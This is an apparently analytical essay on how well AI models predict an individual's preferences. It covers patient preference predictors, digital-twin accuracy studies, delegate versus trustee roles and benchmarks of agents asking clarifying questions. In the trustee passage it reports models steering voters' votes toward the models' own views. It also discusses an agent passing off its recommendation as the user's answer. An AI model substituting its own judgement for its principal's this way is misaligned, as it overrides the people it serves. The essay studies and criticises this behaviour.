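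A high accuracy score may reflect little knowledge of the individual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. The surrogates were right in 96% of cases, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a rule that always predicted "yes" would have been right in 97.5%. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. *Kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.18 for this question. A principal model could likewise reach a high match rate by learning what almost everyone wants, while missing the few cases in which this person differs.

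In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a rule that deliberately used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. When a scenario gave no odds of recovery, the researchers applied the rule according to whether the wording sounded hopeful.

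In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it as using large surveys to record people's age, religion, education, values and medical experience, and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would choose. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version, the *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, which is one of the main models for medical decisions. It is a language model further trained on one patient's digital footprint, such as their social media posts.

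There is much more argument about P4 than evidence. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), research has not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than surrogates do. Even a good trial would have to rely on hypothetical answers, because nobody can find out what a patient in a coma would want at that moment. The same paper cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable but around 30% changed unpredictably, so a prediction that was accurate last year may be wrong now.

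### Whether a prediction respects the patient

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) describes the objection that the original predictor relies on correlations with traits such as age or race, which do not reflect the patient's own values as a medical decision should. Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, this is strong evidence that he would refuse too, but he would be unlikely to give their refusal as his reason.

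The obvious reply is that the prediction only has to identify the person's choice, which he would have made for his own reasons. Relatives also guess from evidence that was never anyone's reason for choosing, such as how he reacted when a friend was dying. I think this reply is right about accuracy.

 It is weaker as a justification to the family, who may want to know what about this man supports the decision.

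P4 is meant to answer the objection by learning from the patient's own words. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends the approach by arguing that substituted judgment ties the decision to values the patient held when last able to decide. Personal data doesn't fully answer the critics, though. A model trained on someone's posts might predict a refusal because their vocabulary is typical of a religious group, which would still be relying on a population correlation. To rule this out, the model would have to cite something the patient wrote that is relevant to the treatment.

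A second objection is that prediction bypasses the patient's autonomy, since a choice matters partly because the person made it. Defenders can reply that an unconscious patient cannot choose, so the alternative is a guess by a relative or a doctor. A person can also exercise autonomy by picking the predictor in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in an advance directive whether they want a chosen surrogate or the predictor to decide.

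Many people seem to care who makes a decision, not just how accurate it is. In a study reported by Frey (2014), 668 people imagined being patients or surrogates and were most satisfied with a surrogate whom the patient had chosen, although a second study, of 64 families, found little difference in accuracy between the ways of deciding. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

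### When the person is there to answer

The case for substitution is much weaker for the clinic's engineer, who can answer in a few minutes. An unconscious patient can't answer, so even a prediction with 68% accuracy may be the best anyone can do. When adults can decide for themselves, doctors ask them instead of applying substituted judgment, and follow their answer even if a relative would have predicted something else.

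The engineer is often asleep or busy, and waiting delays the work. This is a reason to get permission beforehand rather than let the principal model decide without it. An engineer can write down which questions the agent may settle overnight and which must wait until morning. Agency law provides for advance permission even in cases of permanent incapacity, by letting a person sign a document that keeps an agent's authority in force after the person loses the capacity to decide.

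The model can also draft answers for the engineer, who, unlike a patient in a coma, can check each predicted answer and confirm or reject it.

### Preferences that people form by answering

Predicting a person's choice assumes that there is a preference to predict. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence that often there isn't. They offered people pairs of gambles with nearly the same expected value. In one pair, the first gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people said they would rather play the safer gamble, but when asked to price each one, many of the same people put a higher price on the riskier one.

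Someone with a fixed ranking of the two gambles would rank them the same way whether choosing between them or pricing them. The usual explanation for the difference is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the amount, because a price is also an amount of money. On this theory of *constructed preferences*, people often work out what they want while they answer, and the form of the question affects the result.

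When a person's answer depends on how a question is worded, a model of that person has a different answer to predict for each wording. The clinic's engineer might answer "seven years" if the agent asks how long patients may need their records, and "two years" if it asks how much old data the clinic should expose to a possible leak. If a model predicts "two years", it may have predicted only the engineer's response to the second wording rather than a stable preference.

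The economist Charles Plott proposed a different account, in which people have underlying preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. Plott would expect an engineer who has built several booking systems to have found a stable view on retention, while a strict constructivist would still expect the engineer's answer to depend on the wording of the question. The difference matters little in practice for an engineer who has never thought about retention, because either way that engineer cannot yet report a considered view.

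A model might be able to predict what the engineer would decide after thinking it over, but that decision may depend on which examples the engineer sees, in what order, and which option the agent recommends. An agent that imagines this process has to choose all of these itself, so it partly chooses the answer. The engineer may also have to defend the policy to the records officer later without knowing the arguments for it.

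### Delegates and trustees

If the engineer has no view, or has a bad one, the model could try to give the answer that would be best for the engineer. Political theorists have long debated whether a representative should act as a *delegate*, who does what the voters would do, or a *trustee*, who does what the representative judges best for them. Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gives up his judgement to their opinion betrays them. A match rate measures how well a principal model acts as a delegate.

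*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the delegate and trustee roles in language models. GPT-4o was used to write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. Four models, now rather old, then voted on each voter's behalf on policies where experts disagree, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and on policies where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. Each model acted as a delegate by predicting how the voter would vote, and as a trustee by estimating how good "yes" and "no" would be for that voter.

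In one version, the trustee gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The total for an option was

*U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅*

where *u₀* is the score for the first five years and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while "no" scores 60 and then 40. With *α* at 1, "yes" wins by 340 to 260. With *α* at 0.2, "no" wins by about 70 to 55. So the trustee's vote depends on a number that somebody has to choose, and the voter may not agree with that choice.

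Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy. On the contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards that opinion:

| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's own view | Long-term trustee votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

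Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92% on average. The change was largest for voters who initially disagreed with the models. Agreement with the models' own views on contested policies rose from 19% to nearly 62% among Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% among Democratic profiles.

Trustees also moved towards the experts' view on policies where experts agree, which is an apparent benefit. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, agreeing with the experts slightly less on average as a trustee, mainly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording. But every model's own opinion on these policies already matched the experts', so the experiment cannot show whether a trustee reasoned well about a voter's interests or simply substituted its own view. The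 results on contested policies suggest at least some substitution. The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted real votes or whether the trustees served anyone's real interests.

For the clinic, a trustee's answer would be close to the recommendation the agent already makes in a grilling session. The engineer can refuse it if the agent openly gives it as advice, but loses that chance if the agent presents it as the engineer's answer. Burke's voters at least knew whose judgement they were getting, and they could replace him. He withdrew from the next election in Bristol when he saw he would lose.

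Agency law combines the two roles. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, which requires judgement, but must also follow the principal's lawful instructions. So an agent that thinks two years is a mistake should tell the engineer, then use two years if the engineer insists and has the right to decide.

### A twin that represents but does not commit

*From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) proposes a stricter limit for models that speak to a person's colleagues. Its *twin agent* passes on what an absent person knows and how that person tends to think, but it should never impersonate the person or commit to anything on their behalf. The records officer could ask the engineer's twin what the engineer is likely to think of a seven-year period and use the answer to prepare for a meeting, but could not treat it as the engineer's agreement.

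The proposal comes from design discussions for a simulated workplace, not from tests with users. Its main argument is about colleagues who doubt an answer. Suppose the twin replies that the engineer would accept seven years, which surprises the officer. The twin's information about the engineer may be incomplete, the officer may not know the engineer's real view, or the language model may have made something up. The officer cannot tell which without asking the engineer. People normally learn when to trust a tool by seeing its mistakes, but a colleague who never hears the real answer cannot learn where the twin makes mistakes.

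Andersson and Elmqvist therefore want the twin to mark whether it is relaying something the person wrote or inferring a view, and to link to the document if one exists. This would help the officer distinguish "the engineer wrote in the project brief that storage is cheap" from a guess about retention. They also want colleagues to be able to send their doubts back to the person easily.

A ban on all commitments may be stricter than necessary. If the engineer has told colleagues that the twin may accept meeting invitations, letting it do so seems reasonable. The ban makes more sense where colleagues can't tell what the engineer has permitted. Even then, it may not prevent commitments in practice. If the officer hears "probably seven years" from the twin and orders the storage that afternoon, the engineer will find it much harder to choose two years.

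## Experiments on how accurately models predict one person's answers

When the engineer's twin answers "probably seven years", the records officer can't tell how reliable that answer is. Researchers can estimate the reliability of such answers by collecting data on real people, having a model predict each person's answers to further questions, and comparing the predictions with their actual answers. Published accuracy figures mostly fall between 70% and 88%, but they don't all measure the same thing, and some would be almost as high if the model had no data on the person.

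### What an accuracy figure measures

A match rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Random guessing between two options is right half the time on average. A model with no data on a person can do far better by predicting what most people choose, as always predicting "yes" would have done in the stroke study.

Many survey questions ask for a rating rather than a choice. Researchers then usually give partial credit:

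*accuracy = 1 − (average distance between predicted and actual answers ÷ range of the scale)*

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. This makes high scores easy to get. A model that answers 4 to everything is never more than three points off, so it can't score below 0.5.

Correlation across people measures whether the people predicted to give higher answers to a question actually did. A correlation of 0 means the predictions contain no information about who answers higher, and 1 means they track the differences between people perfectly.

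*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a model can score well on accuracy while barely distinguishing one person from another. In its example, two people with similar demographics rate how strongly they feel a lack of control, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model given much more data predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so both models have an accuracy of 0.833, but only the model with more data distinguishes the two people. The real answers to this question showed a similar pattern. Predictions from demographics alone had an accuracy of 0.892 but a correlation of only 0.105, while predictions from hundreds of personal answers had an accuracy of 0.907 and a correlation of 0.555.

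The most useful comparison for a principal model is with the same language model given no personal data. If both predict that the clinic's engineer will say "two years", the personal data didn't improve that prediction.

### Interviews with a thousand people

The most widely quoted figure is the 85% that Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, following a script by sociologists about people's life stories and views on society. The participants then answered surveys and played games for money, and repeated both two weeks later. To make each digital twin, the researchers put the participant's whole interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

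On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the twins picked the person's actual answer 68.85% of the time. The people themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 81.25% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is 0.85, which The Decoder, a technology news site, reported as "85% accuracy". That makes it sound as if the twins got 85 answers in 100 right.

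As a baseline, random guessing would be right 27.03% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 0.33 after the same division. Twins that had only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71, and twins that had the interviews scored 0.14 higher.

Dividing by self-consistency makes some sense, because it's unfair to expect a model to predict answers that people change from one fortnight to the next. But the ratio can exceed 1. Suppose the engineer would answer "two years" on 80% of days and "seven" on the rest. Two answers given on different days would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts "two" would be right 80% of the time, for a ratio of 1.18. An agent deciding whether to ask the person needs the model's raw accuracy, because the ratio only compares the model with the person's own earlier answer.

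Not much of the interview was necessary. The ratio was still 0.79 after the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, and 0.83 when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary. But for choices in five economic games, such as how much money to share with another player, predictions from interviews were no more accurate than predictions from demographics.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues ran the twins on Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model than the GPT-4o used in the original. They also removed 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something in the interview script. Accuracy from the interviews was 69.4%, almost the same as in 2024. The questions differ slightly, but two years of progress in language models seems to have made little difference. Adding each person's answers to other survey questions helped more, raising accuracy by about three points.

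One reason may be that the interviews don't contain most of the answers. By the researchers' count, a transcript includes the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably relies on what similar people tend to think.

The games remained just as hard to predict. If a model simply predicted the average choice for everybody, its error was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, however much personal data they had, whereas people's own repeated choices differed by 0.21. These were the only tests in the study where participants had money at stake. (Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.)

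### New questions for the same people

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) provides a larger data set that other researchers can use. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and other topics. Each person spent an average of 2.42 hours answering. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from these answers had an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after dividing by how consistent people's own answers were. But the test used well-known experiments that may have been in the language model's training data, and it didn't compare the twins with a model given only demographics.

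In a harder test, Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and sharing news, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant, using that person's earlier answers. The researchers compared the two sets of answers on 164 outcomes.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Share of the gap between random and perfect | Correlation |
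|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0% | 0.001 |
| The questions, but no personal data | 0.734 | 28.3% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 31.5% | 0.145 |
| Over 500 personal answers | 0.748 | 32.1% | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629, so the twins closed 0.119 of a possible 0.371, about a third of the gap between random and perfect accuracy. Most of that improvement required no knowledge of the person. The 500 answers added about four percentage points over having no personal data, and their gain over demographics alone was not statistically significant. Perfect accuracy is out of reach because people answer inconsistently, so "a third" slightly understates how well the twins did. But inconsistency doesn't explain the tiny difference between the last two rows.

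The personal data did improve the correlation, from 0.145 to 0.197, but even the higher figure accounts for only around 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues conclude that twins are somewhat useful for judging which of two people will respond more favourably to a policy, but hardly better than a generic model at predicting whether a given person will agree with it.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other language models, but none did better overall than GPT-4.1, whose best setting reached a correlation of 0.232. They then trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data plus 650 other participants' real answers to each new question. Even with those answers, which the twins didn't have, its correlation was below 0.29. Two and a half hours of questions about personality and reasoning may not reveal much about whether someone would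 share a particular article.

This probably also explains why Park and colleagues got better results. Their survey questions were closer to what people had already talked about or answered. In their revision, twins with both interview and survey data agreed with the real person on 73% of questions and with a generic model, which had no personal data, on 64%. Peng and colleagues' twins, by contrast, gave answers closer to the generic model's (0.175 apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's (0.252 apart).

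Peng and colleagues count this lack of individuality as the first of five distortions. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The second distortion is stereotyping. Although the twins' prompts included hundreds of other answers, their responses were closest to those of a model that had only demographics (0.132 apart). The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

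The twins' opinions were also consistently slanted, and their answers were too rational. Compared with the real participants, twins expressed more trust in other people, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They also gave near-perfect answers to factual questions that people often got wrong. They didn't show the usual human tendency to stay with a preselected option in a new experiment, but they showed it strongly in a famous experiment on the same effect, probably because the model had learned the published result.

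For the clinic, an engineer's twin might apply a rule about medical records that the engineer has never heard of, and give less weight to patients' privacy than the engineer does. Applying the rule could improve the plan, but it would make the twin less accurate at predicting the engineer's answers.

### People who differ from the average

A model can have a low average error and still be far off for unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models read the posts of 125 Facebook users and fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as each user. For openness (roughly, curiosity and interest in new experiences), GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 on a five-point scale. Scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution were off by 0.68, but two small models that saw no posts were off by only 0.47,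 so GPT-4's advantage over the random scores may not have come from the posts.

GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Half of the users scored 4.25 or higher on openness, so a model that guesses high for everyone would be close for many users but far off for those who dislike novelty. Giving the models more posts didn't reliably reduce their errors.

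*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found that newer models' predictions were also pulled towards the middle. They tended to be too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. On the original Twin-2K-500 tasks, six models had accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. But correlations across people between predicted and actual answers to single questions were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

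Zhang and Ma found much higher correlations when they compared each person's answers with the twin's across many questions, instead of comparing many people on one question. This test is easier because nearly everyone agrees more with "I am polite to strangers" than with "I often start arguments", and a model can reproduce that pattern without any personal data. Park and colleagues calculated their 2024 correlations this way, which is one reason their results look so much stronger than those of Peng and colleagues.

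Zhang and Ma also tested whether twins make typical human errors of judgement. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects tested. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins did across the five models with reported rates. A principal model that predicts the sensible answer will be wrong about anyone who doesn't choose it.

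A personality questionnaire adds up answers into one score, assuming that each question relates to the trait in a similar way for everyone. Zhang and Ma tested this assumption for people and their AI twins. The assumption failed for every model on one questionnaire and held only partly on another. So a twin can have the same openness score as its human for different reasons, and then answer a new question about openness differently.

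In one attempt to improve the twins, giving the model only the answers related to the trait worked nearly as well as giving it everything, so relevance seems to matter more than quantity. A few of the engineer's past decisions about storing data may therefore help a principal model more than a long personality profile would. Another attempt corrected each question for the twins' average error, which fixed the group averages but hardly improved predictions of who would answer higher or lower than others.

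### Past choices against written instructions

An agent that works for a developer is more likely to have a file of instructions and a record of past decisions than the developer's life story. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether instructions or past decisions predict a person's choices better. They had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries with different prizes and odds of winning. Each participant then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, with their earlier choices still in view. Finally, participants made 13 new choices between similar lotteries.

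Claude Opus 4.5 predicted participants' new choices from either their earlier choices or the prompt they had written. Some participants' bonuses depended on what the agents chose, so everyone had a reason to write a good prompt. Participants didn't know that the researchers would compare their new choices with the predictions, so they had no reason to match their choices to their prompts to make the agent look accurate.

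| What the prediction used | Match rate |
|---|---|
| No personal data | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The prompt the person wrote | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Predictions based on past choices were three points more accurate than those based on prompts, a small but statistically significant difference. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the prompt, as long as they came from the harder questions. Almost everyone answers the easy questions the same way, so those answers are of little use in predicting how one person will differ from others.

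The 74% averages over very different questions. Claude predicted 99% of choices on the easy ones, where one lottery was plainly better or worth much more on average, and about 70% on the rest. An agent that used the average as *p* would ask too often on the easy questions and slightly too rarely on the others. If an interruption costs $5, a 74% match rate means asking whenever a mistake would cost more than about $19. That threshold rises to $500 at 99% and falls to about $17 at 70%. An agent should therefore keep a separate record for each type of question, and be suspicious of any match rate that includes many questions with obvious answers.

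Ellis and Huang attribute the weaker prompts to people finding it hard to put their preferences into words. Their prompts averaged 239 characters and often mentioned the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and more often weighed the chances and prizes together as an "expected value". Claude's prompts did about as well as the choices, so a written prompt can evidently convey people's preferences.

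Some preferences are particularly hard to describe. Many people prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. In standard economic theory, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change the choice. The description "I like to play it safe" fits the first choice but not the second, whereas a list of past choices includes both. For each reversal of this general kind that a person showed, the match rate fell by 4.1 points with the prompt and by 2.6 points with the past choices. For people who showed none, the two match rates did not differ significantly.

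It's less clear that participants knew what they wanted but failed to express it. Claude wrote its prompts by analysing 13 choices, and the participants may never have noticed the patterns it found. Someone who works out a preference while choosing can't describe it in a prompt beforehand. AI-written descriptions don't always help either. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results held, but the prompts GPT-5.4 wrote did no better than people's own (71%). With Claude's prompts, it reached 74%.

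People also couldn't tell which method worked better for them. The agent based on past choices was more accurate for 46% of participants, the one based on prompts was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When asked to pick one agent to choose for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most participants (82%) picked an agent they expected to be at least as good as the other, so the wrong picks came mostly from wrong expectations. An engineer who is sure that an agent should follow written preferences rather than learn from past decisions may well be wrong, and the agent would do better to test both methods against answers the engineer has confirmed.

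When a person's prompt and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Following the past choices would be more accurate, but the prompt is something the person has deliberately told the agent, and in agency law that counts towards permission in a way that a pattern in old choices may not. If the engineer's instruction to "keep everything" conflicts with the engineer's past choices, the agent has good reason to ask which to follow.

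### What this means for a grilling session

These experiments mostly test attitudes, personality and small choices between ready-made options, which people can make in seconds. The closest equivalents in a grilling session are settled, recurring preferences, such as how to name a table or whether to ship a small version first. For such preferences, the evidence supports having a model learn from the person's past decisions of the same kind, and even a few may help. There is much less reason to expect that the model can apply what it has learned to a new subject.

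The experiments can't distinguish settled preferences from open decisions, because participants had to answer whether or not they had a view. Park and colleagues' participants changed almost one answer in five within two weeks. Some of those changes probably came from carelessness, but others may have come from people who had no settled view. The models also had to answer every question, so the experiments didn't test whether a model could identify the questions it should pass to the person.

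None of these experiments tests professional judgement. A retention period for medical records depends on law, storage costs, security and what colleagues will accept, and the engineer may have to defend it years later. Choosing between two lotteries involves none of that, and the options are given, whereas an agent planning a deletion policy has to work them out. Xu and colleagues' proposal to compare a twin's decisions with a professional's on unseen cases would be a much closer test. It would need cases on which competent professionals disagree, because any competent model could match the engineer on the others.

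## Experiments on whether agents ask the questions that matter

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the questions and the model only had to answer them. An agent that plans the clinic's deletion policy must find the questions itself.

The use of language models to draw out people's preferences with open questions began with GATE (Li and others, 2023). *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) says that GATE prompts a model to find out how the user wants a task done, and that a successor, STaR-GATE, trains a model to ask more useful questions. Both leave the choice of question to the model, as a grilling session does, so the result depends on how well the model chooses.

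### Taking details out of a task

Researchers usually test this by hiding something the agent needs and seeing whether it asks. Early benchmarks did so on a small scale. ClariQ and AmbigQA use short requests with more than one meaning, and QuestBench uses reasoning problems that lack exactly one value. In UserBench, a simulated user reveals preferences over several exchanges. Asking has little downside in these benchmarks because it doesn't interrupt a long piece of work.

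In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to long tasks in office work, software repair and the use of online tools. They started with complete instructions. A language model marked details that an agent would need and couldn't easily guess, and sorted them into four kinds: goal, constraints, inputs (such as which file to use) and context. Software then deleted one or two of these details.

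Deleting text from a task doesn't always remove something important, so Pu and colleagues ran agents on each altered task several times. They call a gap *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and *benign* if the agent reliably worked out the missing detail. They also tried to discard alterations that produced a different but complete task, such as changing "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users". This left 285 tasks.

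The agent can also get a tool for asking the user. A second language model, which has the original instructions, answers questions about the deleted details and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement. On 100 tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on all of them with full instructions, on 47% after the deletions, and on 78% when it could also ask. (A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts works.)

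Pu and colleagues then divide the improvement by the number of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 percentage points on these tasks, but Sonnet asked 186 questions and GPT-5.2 asked about 480. Sonnet therefore gained 0.17 points per question, and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07.

This measure favours agents that rarely ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the study's highest gain per question, 0.24 points on office tasks. It asked in only 18% of its attempts at those tasks, and its overall gain on them was less than five points. Because the measure is an average, it also can't show when another answer is no longer worth the interruption.

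In another experiment, they told Sonnet either that the user was ready to answer or that the user was very busy. It asked the busy user 124 questions and its score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points, while it asked the waiting user 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. That is about 0.13 points per question with the busy user, and about 0.06 for each of the 142 additional questions with the waiting user. Whether the additional questions were worth asking depends on the value of the user's time, which the study doesn't estimate.

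Vague instructions can be worse than missing ones. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, but sometimes noticed the problem more easily when the detail was missing entirely. An engineer who asks the clinic's agent to keep records "for an appropriate period" may therefore get fewer questions than one who doesn't mention a period.

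Because the researchers made each gap themselves, they know what is missing and can measure how much it matters. LHAW is a good test of whether agents notice when a fact or settled preference is missing. It can't test decisions the user hasn't made yet, because the simulated user always has an answer to look up.

### When an answer still helps

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used 84 of the LHAW tasks to test how much the timing of an answer matters. They turned off the agent's tool for asking questions and instead sent the agent the missing detail at a fixed point, set relative to the number of steps a fully informed agent takes. The table gives the share of tasks solved in two of the three kinds of work.

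| Missing detail | Full instructions | Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, software repair | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, software repair | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, the agent had to learn the goal almost at once. When it didn't learn the goal until 30% of the way through, success fell to 50%. Getting missing inputs early mattered less, perhaps because agents can find some of them by exploring.

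In the software tasks, even an answer that came 90% of the way through was better than none, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Each row rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. In office tasks, the third kind of work, agents failed so often even with full instructions that the timing of an answer could hardly matter.

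The important factor is probably how much finished work has to be redone because of the answer. Suppose the clinic's agent writes and tests a script that deletes old accounts, then learns that the engineer wanted to keep the accounts but remove the patients' names. Most of the work is wasted. If it learns at the same point which server holds the backups, it may only have to change one line. A grilling session avoids much of this waste because the questions come before the work starts, but it can't cover questions that only come up during the work.

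Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask a simulated user questions at any point. Each model ran 100 sessions on office tasks with a detail missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 did ask, its first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Sonnet's came 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal.

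A rate of 52% doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 is an "over-clarifier", as the paper labels it, because every task had a gap, although agents could fill some of the gaps themselves. GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Sonnet but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with Sonnet's 11%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that Sonnet asked better questions.

### Facts that change the plan

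To judge whether agents ask good questions, researchers need to know what each answer is worth. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built Ask2Decide, a benchmark in which software can calculate that value. It has 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses or routing delivery vans. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An *operator*, played by a person or a language model, knows several things the records leave out.

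In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The records say vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but the operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't change the best plan, though it sounds just as important. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a "twin" of the first. *Decoy* is a clearer name, since the fact has nothing to do with digital twins.

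Each plan has a loss. An unworkable plan has a loss of 1, and a workable one loses the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The value of knowing a fact *h* is its *regret*:

*regret(h) = min over all plans x of max(loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true)*

The software finds the worse of the two cases for each plan, then picks the plan whose worse case is least bad. Regret is zero when the same plan is best in both cases. Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't depend on how likely each answer is.

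A fact has no regret if it doesn't change the best decision, even when it is bad news. In a task about blending sweets, the best possible profit is $2,800, but an outdated price for glucose syrup makes it look like $3,250. Asking for the correct price gains nothing because the best blend stays the same, whereas the correct price of maltose does change the blend.

The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows, so no fixed list of important questions could capture it. In the ride task, vehicle 1's earlier return has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 by itself, but 0.141 once the agent knows the rest.

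The operator answers only questions about a specific thing, so "any other constraints?" gets the agent nowhere. The operator can send up to 15 messages. If the operator rejects the first plan, the agent can revise it twice. Tang and colleagues tested four current models with a simulated operator:

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Decoys learned | First plans that were unworkable |
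|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models had every fact from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that change the best plan and 32–41% of the decoys. The margins of error overlap for each model, so the gap between the two rates may be even smaller. On 17 larger tasks, the gap disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions there, 11.2 per task, but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the decoys.

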